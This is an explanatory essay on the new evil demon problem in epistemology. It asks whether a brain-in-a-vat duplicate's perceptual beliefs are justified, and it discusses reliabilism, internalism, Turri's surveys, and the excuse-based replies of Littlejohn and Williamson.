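# Warrant for beliefs formed in deceptive or simulated environments

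## The deceived subject and the terms used to assess her beliefs

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the standards for good belief. Epistemologists consider cases in which someone reasons carefully from what she sees and hears, but a machine or a demon produces those sights and sounds and misleads her completely. They disagree about whether her beliefs are justified. The answer bears on what justification is, particularly on whether it has anything to do with getting things right.

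The standard example has two characters, whom the philosopher Peter Graham calls Norma and Vicki in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Norma is an ordinary adult with good eyesight and hearing, out for a walk in a park. She looks at a pond and comes to believe, correctly, that there is a duck on it. Most of the other beliefs she forms through her senses that day are also true.

Vicki is Norma's psychological duplicate. Everything looks and sounds to her exactly as it does to Norma, and she too comes to believe that there is a duck on the pond. But Vicki is floating in a vat of nutrients, and a massive computer feeds her sensory systems the same experiences that Norma has in the park. She does not suspect this and could not detect it if she tried. Almost all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, though she can still be right about other things, such as that two and three make five,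 or that she seems to be looking at something green.

### From the demon to the vat

The case of the deceived subject descends from Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), in which he looked for grounds to doubt his opinions to find out which were certain. He first noted that his senses had sometimes misled him, and then that dreams can be hard to tell from waking life. Next he considered that an all-powerful God might have arranged for there to be no earth and no sky while everything still appeared as it does, and might even make him go wrong whenever he added two and three. Finally, because his old opinions kept returning, he resolved to suppose that a "malignant demon" had used all its skill to deceive him, so that colours, sounds and his own hands were illusions.

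Twentieth-century philosophers replaced the demon with machines. In 1968, James Cornman and Keith Lehrer imagined a cap whose operator could produce any hallucination in the wearer. Gilbert Harman, in *Thought* (1973), suggested that you might be lying on a laboratory table with wires running from a large computer into your head. Hilary Putnam made the brain in a vat famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He argued that we cannot be lifelong brains in vats, based on a theory about what such a brain could mean by its words.

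Descartes's victim may have no body at all, whereas Vicki at least has a brain. Graham doubts that disembodied minds are possible, but he thinks a brain in a vat clearly is. The vat is therefore the better test for a theory of justification, since a defender of the theory cannot easily dismiss it as impossible.

### The old question and the new one

Descartes's question, "How do I know that I am not deceived?", is one that a person asks about herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives the modern version in three steps. Applied to the park, the argument is that (1) if Norma knows that there is a duck on the pond, then she knows that she is not a brain in a vat; (2) she does not know that she is not a brain in a vat; and therefore (3) she does not know that there is a duck on the pond. The argument depends mostly on the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia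 of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* explains that the sceptic supports this step by arguing that if Norma were in a vat, her experience would be just as it is now. The same reasoning applies to all her beliefs about the world outside her mind, so if it works, she knows nothing about that world.

We stipulate what the old question puts in doubt: Norma is in the park and Vicki is in the vat. The new question is whether Vicki's beliefs are justified. Nobody has to work out from the inside which of the two she is, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* treats the new problem as not primarily a sceptical one.

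Proving that no human being has ever been in a vat would refute the sceptic, but it would not settle whether Vicki's beliefs are justified. She would still be a possible person, and a theory of justification has to be right about possible people too. Lehrer and Stewart Cohen first published this new problem in 1983, and Cohen developed it a year later. They directed it at theories that tie justification to reliability, because Vicki seems just as justified as Norma although her senses almost never lead her to the truth. Philosophers have called it the new evil demon problem ever since.

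### Belief, knowledge, rationality and warrant

To believe something is to take it to be the case, and a belief is true when things are as the believer takes them to be. Neither notion involves praise or blame, but justification does. It is the positive standing a belief has when someone holds it properly with respect to truth. The qualification "with respect to truth" matters because beliefs can have other merits. A patient's confidence that she will recover may help her recover, but this does not show that she holds the belief on a proper basis.

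Knowledge requires more than true belief. *Reliabilism and Its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) gives the example of someone who believes, for no good reason, that the number of stars in the universe is even. If the number happens to be even, the person has guessed right but does not know it. A long tradition therefore held that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. In one of his cases, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, Smith has very good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by coincidence, so he does not have knowledge.

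Philosophers usually think that a false belief can be justified, even though it cannot be knowledge. If a friend who has always been honest lies to you, you may end up with a belief that is false but justified. There is no duck on the pond, so Vicki does not know that there is one, but she may still be justified in believing it.

In the sense relevant to Vicki, a person is rational to the extent that her beliefs fit her own experiences, memories and other beliefs. Few philosophers would call Vicki irrational. She seems to see a duck in plain view and has no evidence against it, so it is sensible for her to believe that there is a duck. Many writers use "rational" and "justified" to mean the same thing, and on that usage Vicki's belief is also justified. Others hold that a person can believe rationally without being justified, so treating the two words as equivalent requires an argument.

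The word "warrant" has two uses that are easy to confuse. In books published in 1993, Alvin Plantinga uses it for whatever property turns a true belief into knowledge when the belief has enough of it. This property can be called "knowledge-level warrant". Smith's belief about Ford and Barcelona is justified but does not have enough of it. Graham, drawing on Tyler Burge's work, uses "warrant" more broadly, as interchangeable with "justification", for a property that provides a good route to true belief and knowledge.

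A belief can be justified in this broad sense even if the believer cannot defend it. Small children cannot give reasons for their perceptual beliefs, yet Graham counts many of those beliefs as warranted. Adults often cannot give reasons for a belief because they have forgotten where they learned it. The belief can still be justified if the original evidence was good and memory has preserved the belief.

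### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers call a mental state factive if being in it guarantees that its content is true. Norma sees that there is a duck on the pond, and this state is factive because nobody can see that there is a duck where there is none. Seeming to see a duck and believing that there is one are not factive. Norma and Vicki share all their non-factive states but differ in what surrounds those states.

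Internalism is the view that justification depends only on the subject's non-factive mental states and the relations among them. If it is correct, Norma and Vicki cannot differ in justification, because they share the same states and relations. Externalism is the view that justification also depends on facts outside those states, such as whether a person's eyesight is reliable. Beddor describes the internalist tradition slightly differently, as explaining justification by factors accessible to a person's mind. The two descriptions usually have the same implications for Vicki, since reflection gives her no access to the vat.

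### Goldman's theory

The best-known externalist theory comes from Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman wanted to explain why some beliefs are justified and others are not, without using any notion that already presupposes justification. Saying that a belief is justified when the reasons for it are good, for example, leaves unexplained what makes reasons good. He therefore used only notions such as belief, truth, cause and frequency.

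His argument starts from how people form their beliefs. Nelson, a character he invents, believes a very complex mathematical truth. Since a mathematical truth could not have been false, his belief is about as safe from error as a belief can be. But Nelson reached it through utterly confused reasoning and it is not justified, so the fault must lie in what caused the belief.

Goldman then asks which causes of belief are good ones. Wishful thinking, guesswork, emotional attachment and hasty generalisation all produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection normally produce justified ones. He thinks this is because the first group of processes often leads to error and the second mostly leads to truth. Justification also increases with reliability. If Jones thinks he has seen a mountain goat, his belief is better justified if he had a good look from 30 yards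 than if he caught a glimpse from far away, and the good look is also the more reliable way to spot goats.

These examples make a reasonable case for reliabilism, but its main rival, evidentialism, can also explain them. Evidentialism holds that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. A person who guesses has no evidence, and a good look at a goat provides more evidence than a glimpse. Good evidence and reliable processes go together in ordinary life, so it is hard to tell from ordinary examples which of them justifies a belief. Vicki's case is useful because it separates the two, at least on the common assumption that her experiences are her evidence. She has as much evidence as Norma, but the processes that form her beliefs are not reliable.

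According to the simple form of process reliabilism, the theory Goldman arrived at, a belief is justified if and only if the process that formed it tends to yield true beliefs. A process here is a general way of getting from inputs to beliefs, which many people can use on many occasions. Goldman decided, "with some hesitation", to count only events inside the believer's nervous system as parts of the process. Norma and Vicki therefore use the same process, taking perceptual experience at face value, although a pond ultimately causes the experience in one case and a computer does in the other.

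The process that produces a belief fits many descriptions, such as vision, vision of a duck, or vision in good light on a Tuesday afternoon, and the share of true beliefs may differ between them. The generality problem is how to decide which description counts. Without an answer, the theory yields no definite assessment of the belief.

### Counting true beliefs

Reliability is usually measured by a truth ratio, the number of true beliefs a process produces divided by the total number it produces. If Norma forms 100 beliefs on her walk by taking her experience at face value, and 95 of them are true, the ratio is 0.95. One of her five false beliefs is that a plastic decoy is a duck. According to the theory, that belief is also justified, because it came from the same reliable process as the others.

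Vicki forms the same 100 beliefs by the same process, but only one is true, so her ratio of true beliefs to all her beliefs is 0.01. The true one is her belief that it is raining, which happens to match the weather outside the laboratory. It is no better justified than the other 99, because justification depends on the track record of the process.

Goldman thought that the ordinary notion of justification is too vague to settle exactly how high the ratio must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the threshold can be lower than 1.0 but presumably has to be quite a lot higher than 0.5. The vagueness hardly matters for Norma and Vicki, as neither is close to the threshold.

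How reliable a process is depends on the circumstances in which we count its true beliefs. Goldman left it open whether "tends to" refers to how often a process actually yields truth or to how often it would do so across a range of realistic situations. In the simple theory, as Graham states it, we count the true beliefs that the process yields in the believer's own world, whichever possible world (a complete way that things could be) that is. The circumstances in which a theory tells us to measure reliability are its reference circumstances, so in the simple theory they are the subject's own. We therefore measure in-place reliability, the share of a process's beliefs that are true where the subject actually is. The in-place reliability of taking experience at face value is high in Norma's world and close to zero in Vicki's, so the simple theory implies that Norma's perceptual beliefs are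 justified and Vicki's are not.

Because Vicki's perceptual beliefs are unjustified, they can't justify the conclusions she draws from them. Reasoning can't be expected to produce truths when it starts from falsehoods, so Goldman requires it to be only conditionally reliable, which means that it mostly yields true beliefs when the beliefs that go into it are true. Vicki's reasoning meets this requirement as easily as Norma's. For example, she validly infers that there is a bird on the pond from her belief that there is a duck on the pond. But Goldman also requires the beliefs that go into an inference to be justified. Vicki's belief about the duck is not justified, so this inference does not justify her belief about the bird. The same holds for whatever else she infers from her senses, however well she reasons.

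Goldman added a condition to this theory to handle a case he imagined. Jones's parents, whom Jones has excellent reason to trust, tell him a made-up story that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his apparent memories of that year are false. Jones goes on believing his memories, which are in fact genuine and reliably formed. Goldman judged that these beliefs are not justified, because the story gives Jones a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a justification he would otherwise have. Under the added condition, the believer must not have another reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought about what his parents told him. Vicki has no such information, so the condition doesn't count against her beliefs. It can't help justify them either, because it only makes justification harder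 to get.

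## The argument that a deceived subject is as justified as we are

Lehrer and Cohen thought that the simple theory gives the wrong verdict on Vicki. Applied to her, their argument runs as follows, based on the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

1. Vicki's perceptual beliefs are no less justified than Norma's.
2. Norma's perceptual beliefs are justified.
3. The process that forms Vicki's perceptual beliefs is unreliable.
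4. Therefore, a belief can be justified even though the process that formed it is unreliable.

The encyclopedia treats (2) as a background assumption, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If Norma's beliefs were unjustified, Vicki's could also be unjustified without being any less justified than Norma's.

Simple process reliabilism holds that reliability is necessary for justification and, leaving defeaters aside, sufficient for it. The conclusion contradicts only the claim that reliability is necessary. To challenge the claim that it is sufficient, a critic needs a case in which a reliably formed belief seems unjustified. Laurence BonJour gives the example of a person who has reliable clairvoyance but no reason to think she has it. Many philosophers doubt that the beliefs she forms this way are justified.

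John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, two internalists whom Graham quotes, drew a much stronger conclusion in 1999, that reliability "has nothing to do with epistemic justification". This does not follow from (4). A sprinkler can wet a lawn without rain, but rain still wets lawns. Likewise, reliability might contribute to Norma's justification even if Vicki gets hers some other way.

In *New Lessons from Old Demons*, Thomas Grundmann objects to a broader version of (3), that every process is unreliable in a demon's world. The victim's introspection and deduction still work, and Grundmann thinks she can use them to justify beliefs about her surroundings. For example, she can infer that there is a duck from the premises that she represents a duck and that her representations are reliable. This inference is conditionally reliable, though its second premise is false in her world. But (3) concerns only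 the process of taking experience at face value, and Grundmann agrees that perception is unreliable in a demon's world. The dispute is therefore mostly about (1).

### Why Vicki's beliefs seem justified

Philosophers accept (1) mainly on intuition, meaning a judgement they make about the case without first applying a theory to it. *Reliabilism and Demon World Victims* (Wilson Mulnix 2013) describes another of Cohen's cases, which helps explain the appeal of (1). A demon deceives two people in the same world. One reasons by the standards of ordinary logic and the other reasons confusedly, but the demon makes sure that both usually end up with false beliefs. Cohen judged that the good reasoner's beliefs are justified, whereas reliabilism implies that neither person's are. The good reasoner's beliefs do seem better in some way, and their track record can't explain why. However, the case doesn't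 show that her beliefs are as justified as those of someone who isn't deceived.

Cohen himself defended (1) by arguing that justification is normative, because it concerns how a person ought to believe. He wrote in 1984 that someone whose belief is appropriate to the available evidence is "not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". Vicki's belief about the duck fits her evidence, and the vat is beyond her ken, so on Cohen's view the vat should not count against her belief.

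But a normative notion can depend on facts that a person has no way of knowing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of permissibility. We excuse people who do something impermissible because they were blamelessly ignorant of some fact, but we do not conclude that the act was permissible. Cohen therefore needs the further claim that justification depends only on things for which we can hold the believer responsible.

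One way to defend this claim is to say that a justified belief is one that violates no duty. If people have a duty not to hold unjustified beliefs, and Vicki's belief is unjustified, then she has failed in that duty. If people are to blame whenever they fail in a duty, as Plantinga suggested in describing the traditional view, then she is to blame for believing there is a duck on the pond. That seems much too harsh, since she looked as carefully as Norma did and had no sign that anything was wrong.

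The argument works only for what Plantinga called subjective duty. If a manufacturer fills a bottle with a drug other than the one on the label, a nurse who relies on the label and gives a patient the wrong drug fails in her objective duty to give the right one, but nobody should blame her. If the duty not to hold unjustified beliefs is also objective, Vicki can fail in it without being to blame.

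A different defence of (1) appeals to rationality. Harold Langsam holds that a justified belief is simply one that a person holds rationally. Anyone who calls Vicki irrational should be able to identify a faulty step in her reasoning, but there is none, because Norma takes all the same steps. This seems right about rationality. But Jonathan Sutton, who thinks that only knowledge is justified, denies that being justified is the same as being rational, and he suspects that people dislike externalism largely because they confuse the two.

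One can also accept (1) without appealing to duty or responsibility. Wilson Mulnix distinguishes the claim that we must give both subjects the same verdict from the claim that deceived people are justified because they are epistemically responsible. Richard Fumerton, an internalist, accepts only the first. He thinks that calling a belief justified neither praises nor blames anyone. So an externalist who shows that blameless beliefs can be unjustified has answered Cohen but not Fumerton.

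### Justified, and equally justified

People often confuse the claim that Vicki's beliefs are justified with the claim that they are exactly as justified as Norma's, but neither claim implies the other.

Suppose we score justification out of ten and a belief needs five points to count as justified. Clear experience, with no evidence against it, gives a belief six points, and a reliable process adds three. Vicki's belief about the duck then scores six and Norma's scores nine, so both are justified, but not equally. On this invented scale, reliability is not necessary for justification, so the simple theory is false, but reliability still makes a belief more justified. But if Vicki and Norma are equally justified, Norma's reliability adds nothing to her justification.

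Two beliefs can also be equally justified when neither is justified at all. Fumerton reads the demon case as neutral on whether anyone in it is justified: Vicki's beliefs are justified if and only if Norma's are. Grundmann points out that this claim cannot by itself show that justification is possible without reliability, because that conclusion requires the victim to actually be justified.

Equal justification would still be enough to refute the simple theory. If Norma and Vicki are both justified, then an unreliable process has formed a justified belief, so reliability is not necessary for justification. If neither is justified, then a reliable process has formed an unjustified belief, so reliability is not sufficient.

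The two claims exclude different theories. If Vicki is justified, then reliabilists who flatly deny it are wrong, and so are philosophers who think that only knowledge is justified, since she does not know that there is a duck. But she could still be less justified than Norma, or justified in a different sense. Goldman proposed the latter in 1988. He called beliefs like Vicki's "weakly" justified, meaning that they are held blamelessly although an unreliable process formed them, and reserved "strong" justification for beliefs like Norma's.

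BonJour objected that Goldman's proposal does not capture the intuition that people in a demon's world are "at least as justified in their beliefs as we are in ours". This claim of equality does exclude the proposal if its two kinds of justification are supposed to differ in worth. The objection has no force for someone who feels only that Vicki's beliefs have some merit. Much of the disagreement over reliabilist replies therefore depends on which intuition a critic has in mind.

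A theory consistent with both claims must imply that Vicki's beliefs are as justified as Norma's. Internalist theories can do this, and so can versions of reliabilism that measure reliability outside the vat.

### From reliabilism to every externalist theory

In 2002 Ralph Wedgwood argued that the intuitions behind the new evil demon problem count against all versions of externalism about justification. An externalist might propose that a belief is justified only if some fact outside the subject's mind obtains, for example that her eyesight is reliable or that a duck caused her experience. Someone who meets this condition and has a justified belief could have a mental duplicate who does not meet it. If mental duplicates never differ in justification, the duplicate's belief is justified too, so the condition is not necessary. Beddor applies the same reasoning to theories on which a belief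 is justified only if it amounts to knowledge.

The recipe works against any condition that one duplicate can meet and another can fail, but not against theories on which both duplicates' justification depends on the same external fact. Suppose, for example, that how justified a belief is depends on how well the process that produced it works in Norma's world, whoever uses it. Norma and Vicki use the same process, so their beliefs are equally justified. The recipe therefore works against every externalist theory only if we define externalism as the view that mental duplicates can differ in justification.

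The recipe also needs a premise about all mental duplicates, but Vicki and Norma are only one pair. Jonathan Egeland (2018), in *The demon that makes us go mental*, supports the general premise with an inference to the best explanation. Victims of deception seem exactly as justified as their undeceived duplicates. The best explanation, he argues, is that they have the same non-factive mental states and that these states determine what a person has justification to believe. In his less extreme example, Claire believes that a ring in her collection dates from the Viking Age because she seems to remember that the seller was honest. In fact the seller was a con artist and the ring is a replica. Egeland judges that her belief is no less justified than it would be if the seller had been honest and the ring genuine.

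Clayton Littlejohn, whose objection Egeland discusses, thinks that the intuition supports something weaker than equal justification. He accepts that if one of two mental duplicates is justified in believing something, the other is too, but he argues that they may have different reasons. If Blaire is Claire's mental duplicate but has an honest seller and a genuine ring, Blaire knows that her seller is trustworthy, and this fact is part of her evidence. Claire can't have the corresponding evidence, because her seller is not trustworthy. So perhaps both are justified, but Blaire has more justification than Claire.

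Egeland replies that falsehoods can be evidence, so Claire's false belief about the seller can support her belief about the ring just as Blaire's knowledge supports hers. He infers this from the judgement that the two women are equally justified. A reader who shares that judgement has no reason to give it up, but his reply gives no reason to accept it to someone who thinks Claire is justified but not necessarily as justified as Blaire.

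Other cases seem to favour externalism. In *Radical Externalism*, Amia Srinivasan describes people who form beliefs under "bad ideology", where widespread false beliefs and a system of social oppression support each other. She argues that in such cases it is more intuitive that justification depends on a person's relation to the world than on how things seem from her own perspective. If she is right, the internalist cannot simply extend the verdict on Vicki to all mental duplicates. Intuitions about the demon's victim would then be evidence about one kind of case, and a general theory would also have to fit intuitions about people whose society misleads them.

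### Three claims that cannot all be true

Graham's account of the dispute makes it possible to state the problem without comparing Norma and Vicki at all. It involves three claims:

- **Experience justifies.** In every possible world, a belief that someone forms by taking perceptual experience at face value is justified, unless she has a defeater.
- **Justification requires reliability.** In every possible world, a belief is justified only if the process that formed it is reliable in that world.
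- **Perception is contingently reliable.** Taking experience at face value is reliable in some possible worlds and unreliable in others.

Each of these claims is plausible, but they cannot all be true. Vicki takes her experience at face value and has no defeater, so the first claim implies that her belief is justified. The second then implies that the process that formed it is reliable in her world. But the process is unreliable in her world, which the third claim allows.

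Internalists give up the second claim, so they must explain how justification is connected to truth. Many say that a justified belief is likely to be true given the believer's evidence. Beddor observes that a belief can meet this condition even if the believer formed it in a way that produces far more false beliefs than true ones. Reliabilists doubt that such a loose connection matters.

Another group rejects the first claim and says that Vicki's beliefs are not justified. Graham calls this the "heroic" response, a word he borrows from Ernest Sosa. He lists Sanford Goldberg, Thomas Senor and Jack Lyons among its defenders, though Goldberg has since told Graham that he changed his mind. Defenders argue that justification is supposed to be a good route to truth, and that Vicki's perceptual beliefs have no chance of being true. They usually grant that she is rational.

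Goldman (in several of his papers), Sosa, Tyler Burge and Graham himself keep the first claim and revise the second. They think justification requires reliability in some special circumstances, which need not be the subject's own. If perception is reliable in those circumstances, it can justify Vicki's beliefs even though it is unreliable in the vat. They have to say which circumstances count and why reliability there should help justify the beliefs of someone who is somewhere else.

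These three groups all keep the third claim, because they accept that the vat story describes a possible case. The first claim implies only that Vicki is justified, not that she is as justified as Norma, so a philosopher who denies that the two are equally justified still has to choose what to give up.

### How widely people share the intuition

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists who have discussed the problem share the intuition that the victim is no less justified than we are. BonJour wrote that it is "beyond question at an intuitive level" that the victim has good reasons, and Fumerton reported an "overpowering inclination" to think that her evidence is as good as ours. But these philosophers are reporting their own reactions, and several others, including Sutton, deny that the victim's beliefs are justified.

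In *The Radicalism of Truth-insensitive Epistemology* (2016), the philosopher John Turri reports three experiments with people outside philosophy, all adults in the United States recruited through an online labour market.

The first, with 961 participants, used two stories, neither of which involved vats. In one, Maria owns over ten thousand watches and consults an inventory that she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. The inventory lists a 1990 Rolex Submariner. Some participants read that she owns one and others that she does not. Each participant then answered one question, such as what Maria is justified in believing, what she should believe or what it is rational for her to believe. The possible answers ran from "I definitely have one" (scored as 3) to "I definitely do not have one" (scored as −3).

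The average answer was 1.95 when the inventory was right and 0.39 when it was wrong. When it was right, 72% of participants said that the character should believe outright that she has the watch, compared with 28% when it was wrong. When the inventory was wrong, the most common answer was that she should believe she probably has the watch. The pattern was the same for all six wordings of the question, including those that used the word "justified".

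These results are a problem for the view that truth makes no difference to justification, but they do not support reliabilism. The inventory is equally reliable in both versions of the story, so participants were responding to the truth of Maria's belief rather than the reliability of its source. Reliabilism counts her belief as justified whether or not the watch is there, as it does Norma's belief about the decoy.

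In the second experiment, Turri randomly assigned 210 people to one of three stories about a man named Victor, and analysed the answers of the 165 who passed a comprehension check. In every story, it seems to Victor that he is looking at a fox. In one he is sitting on his patio and there is a fox, in another he is on his patio but there is no fox, and in the third he is a brain in a vat. The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed with each statement.

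| Statement | On the patio, fox present | On the patio, no fox | In the vat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor should believe that he is looking at a fox | 91 | 24 | 39 |
| He has good evidence for it | 79 | 29 | 28 |
| He knows it | 68 | 13 | 21 |
| One could properly blame him for thinking it | 22 | 16 | 19 |

The 24 in the first row corrects Turri's text, which gives 10%. The test statistics he reports fit 11 of the 45 people who read that story, or 24%. His conclusions do not depend on the difference.

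Participants rated the victim much lower than the man who sees a fox, as a heroic reliabilist would. But they rated the victim about the same as the man on the patio who makes an ordinary mistake, with no statistically significant difference on any question. Reliabilism implies that these two differ a great deal, since only the man on the patio has reliable eyesight.

In these two experiments each participant read only one story, so nobody compared the victim with his duplicate. In Turri's third experiment, 91 people read both stories and said who had better evidence for thinking that he was looking at a fox. Seventy-two chose the man on the patio or leaned towards him, 18 said that the evidence was equally good, and one chose the brain in the vat. This is the most direct test of equality, and about four in five participants rejected the claim that the evidence was equal.

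Turri concludes that a brain in a vat is not justified and that the opposite intuition is peculiar to philosophers. The vat experiments do not support so strong a conclusion, because neither used the word "justified". Participants answered questions about evidence and about what Victor should believe, and an internalist could agree with the majority on some readings of both expressions. In ordinary speech, the evidence that there is a fox in the garden may include the fox. Someone who knows that there is no fox may also say that Victor should not believe there is one, meaning only that the belief is mistaken. The answer choices may have encouraged such readings, because participants had to choose between saying that Victor "has good evidence" and that he "only thinks he has good evidence" just after reading that things were not as they seemed to him.

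Participants also knew when a character's belief was false, which the character did not. Psychologists have found that people judge a decision more harshly once they learn that it turned out badly, even if it was sensible at the time. The same bias could lower the ratings of Maria and Victor when their beliefs are false. Turri would answer that truth is part of the ordinary standard. He can cite four earlier experiments from his *Evidence of Factive Norms of Belief and Decision* (2015), which he takes to show that people think one should not believe a falsehood even when the evidence points to it. But a bias and a standard that includes truth would both lower the ratings of false beliefs, so we cannot tell from lower ratings alone which is at work.

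In any case, surveys could not settle whether Vicki is justified, since most people might be wrong about it or might mean something else by "justified". But a philosopher who defends (1) by saying that everyone finds it obvious now has evidence that many people do not, at least when the question is about evidence. Cohen's appeal to what is beyond the subject's ken does not depend on what most people think.

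In the second experiment, only judgments about blame did not vary with whether Victor's belief was true. About a fifth of participants thought one could properly blame him, whichever story they had read. Turri suggests that philosophers may be right that the victim is blameless but wrong to call this justification. His participants seem to have distinguished blamelessness from justification, since their answers about blame did not predict whether they thought Victor should believe in the fox or had good evidence for it.

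## Justified beliefs and excusable beliefs

Turri's suggestion that the victim is blameless but not justified is a common externalist reply to the new evil demon problem. Philosophers who give this reply reject (1), the claim that Vicki's beliefs are no less justified than Norma's. They try to explain its wide acceptance among their colleagues by saying that people mistake Vicki's blamelessness for justification.

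The reply relies on a distinction between justification and excuse, which J. L. Austin urged philosophers to take seriously in 1957. If someone accuses you of doing something bad, you can justify it by arguing that you had sufficient reason to do it. Or you can offer an excuse, conceding that you did not but arguing that nobody should blame you. In an example from Srinivasan, a driver runs over your dog while carefully backing out of the drive. The driver may have an excuse for killing the dog, but has no justification.

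In *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, Littlejohn applies the distinction between justification and excuse to belief. A norm of belief has the form "do not believe something unless condition C obtains". A belief is justified if it breaks no such norm, or breaks one for a sufficient reason. It is excusable if it breaks a norm without sufficient reason but the believer is not to blame. An externalist who thinks that Vicki's belief about the duck is merely excusable must therefore identify a norm that it breaks.

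### Which norm Vicki might break

Reliabilists such as Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor hold that a justified belief must come from a reliable process. Vicki's belief came from an unreliable one, so they consider it unjustified. Graham reports that, in their view, internalists often call her beliefs justified because internalists do not separate justification from rationality, which she does have. These reliabilists deny justification only to the beliefs she bases on her senses, because her arithmetic and introspection still work in the vat.

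Sutton, Littlejohn and Timothy Williamson propose the more demanding condition that a belief is justified if and only if it is knowledge. Littlejohn calls this the knowledge view of justification in *A justification for excuses*. It belongs to knowledge-first epistemology, which uses knowledge to explain justification and evidence rather than the other way round.

The two conditions lead to the same verdict on Vicki's belief about the duck but to different verdicts on some of Norma's beliefs. Reliabilists count Norma's false belief about the plastic decoy as justified. On the knowledge view, she has only an excuse, because nobody can know a falsehood. Smith, in Gettier's case, also has only an excuse, because his belief about Ford and Barcelona is true but not knowledge. So on the knowledge view, Gettier did not find a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge.

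Egeland points out that most epistemologists find it implausible that only true beliefs can be justified. Littlejohn replies that other externalists are poorly placed to make this objection. Cohen used the demon case first against the view that justified beliefs must be true, and then against reliabilism. Many externalists regard the first objection as decisive but are not persuaded by the second, although both rest on the thought that everything seems to the victim just as it does to us. Reliabilists can answer that they allow justified false beliefs for a different reason, namely that they assess a belief by the process that formed it.

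Littlejohn's main criticism of Cohen does not depend on which condition is correct. He agrees that most people react positively to the victim, but he denies that this shows her beliefs conform to the norms of belief, since we would react the same way to someone with a good excuse.

Littlejohn compares Cohen's reasoning with a change of mind by the moral philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross at first held that we have a reason to keep our promises. After considering cases of error, he concluded that we have reason only to try to do what would fulfil the promises we think we have made. Littlejohn thinks that norms that make allowance for every honest mistake lead to the wrong conclusions about what to do, and that Ross overlooked this problem. He suspects that the same thing happens when philosophers adjust the norms of belief until a demon's victim can satisfy them.

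If this is right, the intuition about Vicki is weak evidence for internalism. But it doesn't follow that she merely has an excuse. We would react positively to her whether she had a justification or an excuse, so we can't infer from our reaction which she has.

### Strong and weak justification

Goldman's distinction between strong and weak justification was an early attempt to give Vicki some credit without giving up reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines strong justification as requiring a process that is reliable in the believer's circumstances and weak justification as requiring one that is not, so no belief can have both.

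Norma's and Vicki's beliefs about the duck therefore share no kind of justification, which makes it hard to answer BonJour's objection that deceived people seem no less justified than we are. The encyclopedia discusses dropping unreliability from the definition, so that a belief is weakly justified if and only if the believer is blameless for holding it. Norma's belief then has both kinds of justification and Vicki's has only the weak kind, so the two women are equally justified in the weak sense.

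The repair runs into an objection from Robert Audi about brainwashing. Suppose that someone has brainwashed Boris into believing that there is a duck on the pond. He has no experience as of a duck and no other evidence for one, but he can't help believing it and is not to blame. Vicki's belief seems to have more going for it than his. Neither version of Goldman's distinction captures the difference:

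| Believer | Strongly justified | Weakly justified (Goldman) | Weakly justified (repaired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norma | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vicki | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | No | Yes | Yes |

The same objection applies to anyone who says that Vicki's beliefs have nothing going for them except that she is blameless.

### A justified person with an unjustified belief

Kent Bach and Mylan Engel distinguish between a person's being justified in believing something (personal justification) and her belief's being justified (doxastic justification). Egeland reports that on this approach personal justification is an internalist notion and doxastic justification an externalist one. Norma and Vicki are then equally justified as persons, but only Norma's belief about the duck is justified.

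This proposal handles BonJour's complaint better, because it allows a single kind of justification that both women have to the same degree. It may also handle Boris better, because if being justified as a person requires believing responsibly, and not just being blameless, then Vicki meets this requirement and Boris does not. The proposal would also explain how the demon case misleads people. Littlejohn observes that philosophers often move freely between claims about believers and claims about their beliefs. Cohen's argument concerns beliefs, so an intuition that Vicki herself is justified would not support it without a further step.

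Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel argue, as Egeland reports, that a person cannot be justified in believing something while her belief in it is unjustified. Ordinary usage supports this view. It would be odd to say that a manager was justified in closing a factory but that the closure was unjustified.

A defender of the distinction could retreat to the claim that Vicki remains a careful thinker in the vat, just as a careful nurse remains careful when she gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle. Kvanvig and Menzel's principle does not threaten this claim about Vicki's general character, but the claim is no longer about whether she is justified in believing that there is a duck on the pond, which is what the intuition seemed to be about.

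### Williamson's three norms

Mikkel Gerken objected in 2011 that appeals to excuses are ad hoc. If a critic finds someone who breaks a proposed norm but seems justified, the norm's defender can always reply that this person has only an excuse. Without an independent account of who has an excuse, no example could count against the norm.

Williamson provides such an account. He argues that every primary norm, as he calls it, gives rise to two further norms. The secondary norm is to be disposed to comply with the primary norm. The tertiary norm is to do what someone with that disposition would do in your situation.

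Take promises, where the primary norm is to keep them. Suppose Ana has promised to meet a friend at noon, but a prankster has secretly put her clocks back an hour. She leaves when they show half past eleven and arrives an hour late. She has broken the primary norm, but she satisfies the secondary norm because she is disposed to keep her promises, and the tertiary norm because she did what anyone with that disposition would have done. This gives her an excuse. A person can also satisfy one of these two norms without the other. Someone who hardly ever keeps promises might leave on time for once, and someone who nearly always keeps them might one day not bother.

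Williamson's primary norm for belief is to believe something only if you know it. Norma complies when she believes that there is a duck on the pond, but Vicki doesn't, because in her case there is no duck. Vicki is still disposed to comply, at least if her dispositions depend on how her mind works and not on her surroundings. The computer prevents the disposition from producing knowledge, much as packing material can prevent a fragile glass from breaking. She also satisfies the tertiary norm, because someone disposed to believe only what she knows would believe that there was a duck if she had Vicki's experiences.

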